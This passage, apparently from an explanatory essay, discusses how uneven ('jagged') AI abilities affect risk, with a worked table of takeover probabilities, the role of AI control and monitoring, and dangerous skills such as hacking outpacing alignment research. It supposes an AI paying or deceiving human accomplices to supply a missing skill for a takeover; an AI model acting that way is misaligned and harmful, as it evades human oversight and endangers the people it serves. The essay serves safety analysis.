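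The danger depends on which strength goes with which weakness. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and another that is good at hacking but easy to talk out of its safety rules. The first might mislead many people by accident, while the second would mainly be useful to criminals. Strengths can also hide weaknesses, because people who have seen a model do something brilliant may assume it is good at everything else and check its work less carefully.

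The same paper also gives a reason to think that uneven systems might be safer. Disasters such as a biological attack rarely depend on one skill alone, and a specialist may be unable to carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people to fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues argue that this dependence might make it less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities.

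Suppose a takeover requires four different skills, and another kind of disaster requires only the first of them. The jagged and even systems below have the same average ability.

| System | Chance of success with each skill | Takeover | One-skill disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 99%, 99%, 99%, 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Even | 77% for all four | 35% | 77% |
| Jagged, with a human accomplice | 99%, 99%, 99%, 90% | 87% | 99% |

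The jagged system is less likely to take over by itself but more likely to cause the simpler disaster. Its one weak skill also stops protecting people once someone else supplies that skill, whether a criminal, a person the AI has paid or deceived, or another AI with different strengths. The AI's dependence on humans is therefore a safeguard only if most of the humans involved would refuse to help it.

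Many people might learn the AI's weaknesses if they worked with it every day. Morris and colleagues suggest that jagged systems are more likely to work alongside people, while smoother ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than human workers and then replace many of them at once. Toner also expects teams of humans and AIs to remain useful for some time. She considers this a good sign for AI control, which uses other AI systems to restrict and monitor a model that people can't fully trust. Nobody has yet measured how jaggedness relates to the risk of losing control, and Morris and colleagues call for research on it.

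Giving a jagged AI better judgment would reduce the risk of accidents. It would also help the AI carry out long plans alone, and could narrow the gap between titotal's two thresholds, so that fewer AIs would attempt a takeover and fail. Better judgment therefore makes a jagged AI safer if its goals are good, but more dangerous if they are not.

### Dangerous abilities that arrive first

People could use AI to protect themselves from AI, for example by automating alignment research or improving defenses against hackers and biological weapons. Toner argues that if progress is uneven, these protective abilities could be among the last to arrive, so she wants people to push them forward as hard as they can now. Waiting for better models might make sense if all abilities improved at the same rate.

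There are reasons to expect AI to become good at dangerous skills like hacking before it becomes good at philosophy or alignment research. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, as in coding and hacking. A computer can't check whether a philosophical argument is sound, or whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable AI. Claude models already show this gap. They beat human experts at choosing experiments with clear scores, but are only slightly better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

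Morris and colleagues describe how a sudden improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids and banks before their defenders were ready. AI research might also speed up suddenly. Engineering slows much of it, so a model that was excellent at coding could accelerate it even if its research ideas were poor. This could happen before any system qualified as an AGI, and people who followed only the general level of AI might not expect it.

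If AI speeds up some research more than other research, it can change which results arrive first. Suppose that at today's pace, researchers would need ten years to build a dangerous AI and eight years to learn how to control it, so the method of control would be ready two years before the AI. If AI made the dangerous research five times as fast and the safety research only twice as fast, the dangerous AI would arrive after two years and the method of control after four. For the method of control to arrive first, the speedup of the dangerous research would have to be less than 1.25 times the speedup of the safety research.

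The same abilities often help both attackers and defenders, but they help defenders less when defenders have more to do. A company can use a model that finds security holes to repair its own software, and AI can help alignment researchers with the many experiments and the large amount of code they need. Hugging Face's own AI helped it against OpenAI's agents. But a company must fix a hole on every computer it owns, while an attacker needs only one computer where the hole remains. AI might also help to design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

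Making AI's abilities more even would make people safer if defense is behind attack, but less safe if attack is behind defense. The jaggedness index doesn't show which is behind, since it would stay the same if a model's scores for attack and defense were swapped. Toner proposes making AI uneven in a useful way, with alignment research and defense among its most advanced abilities.
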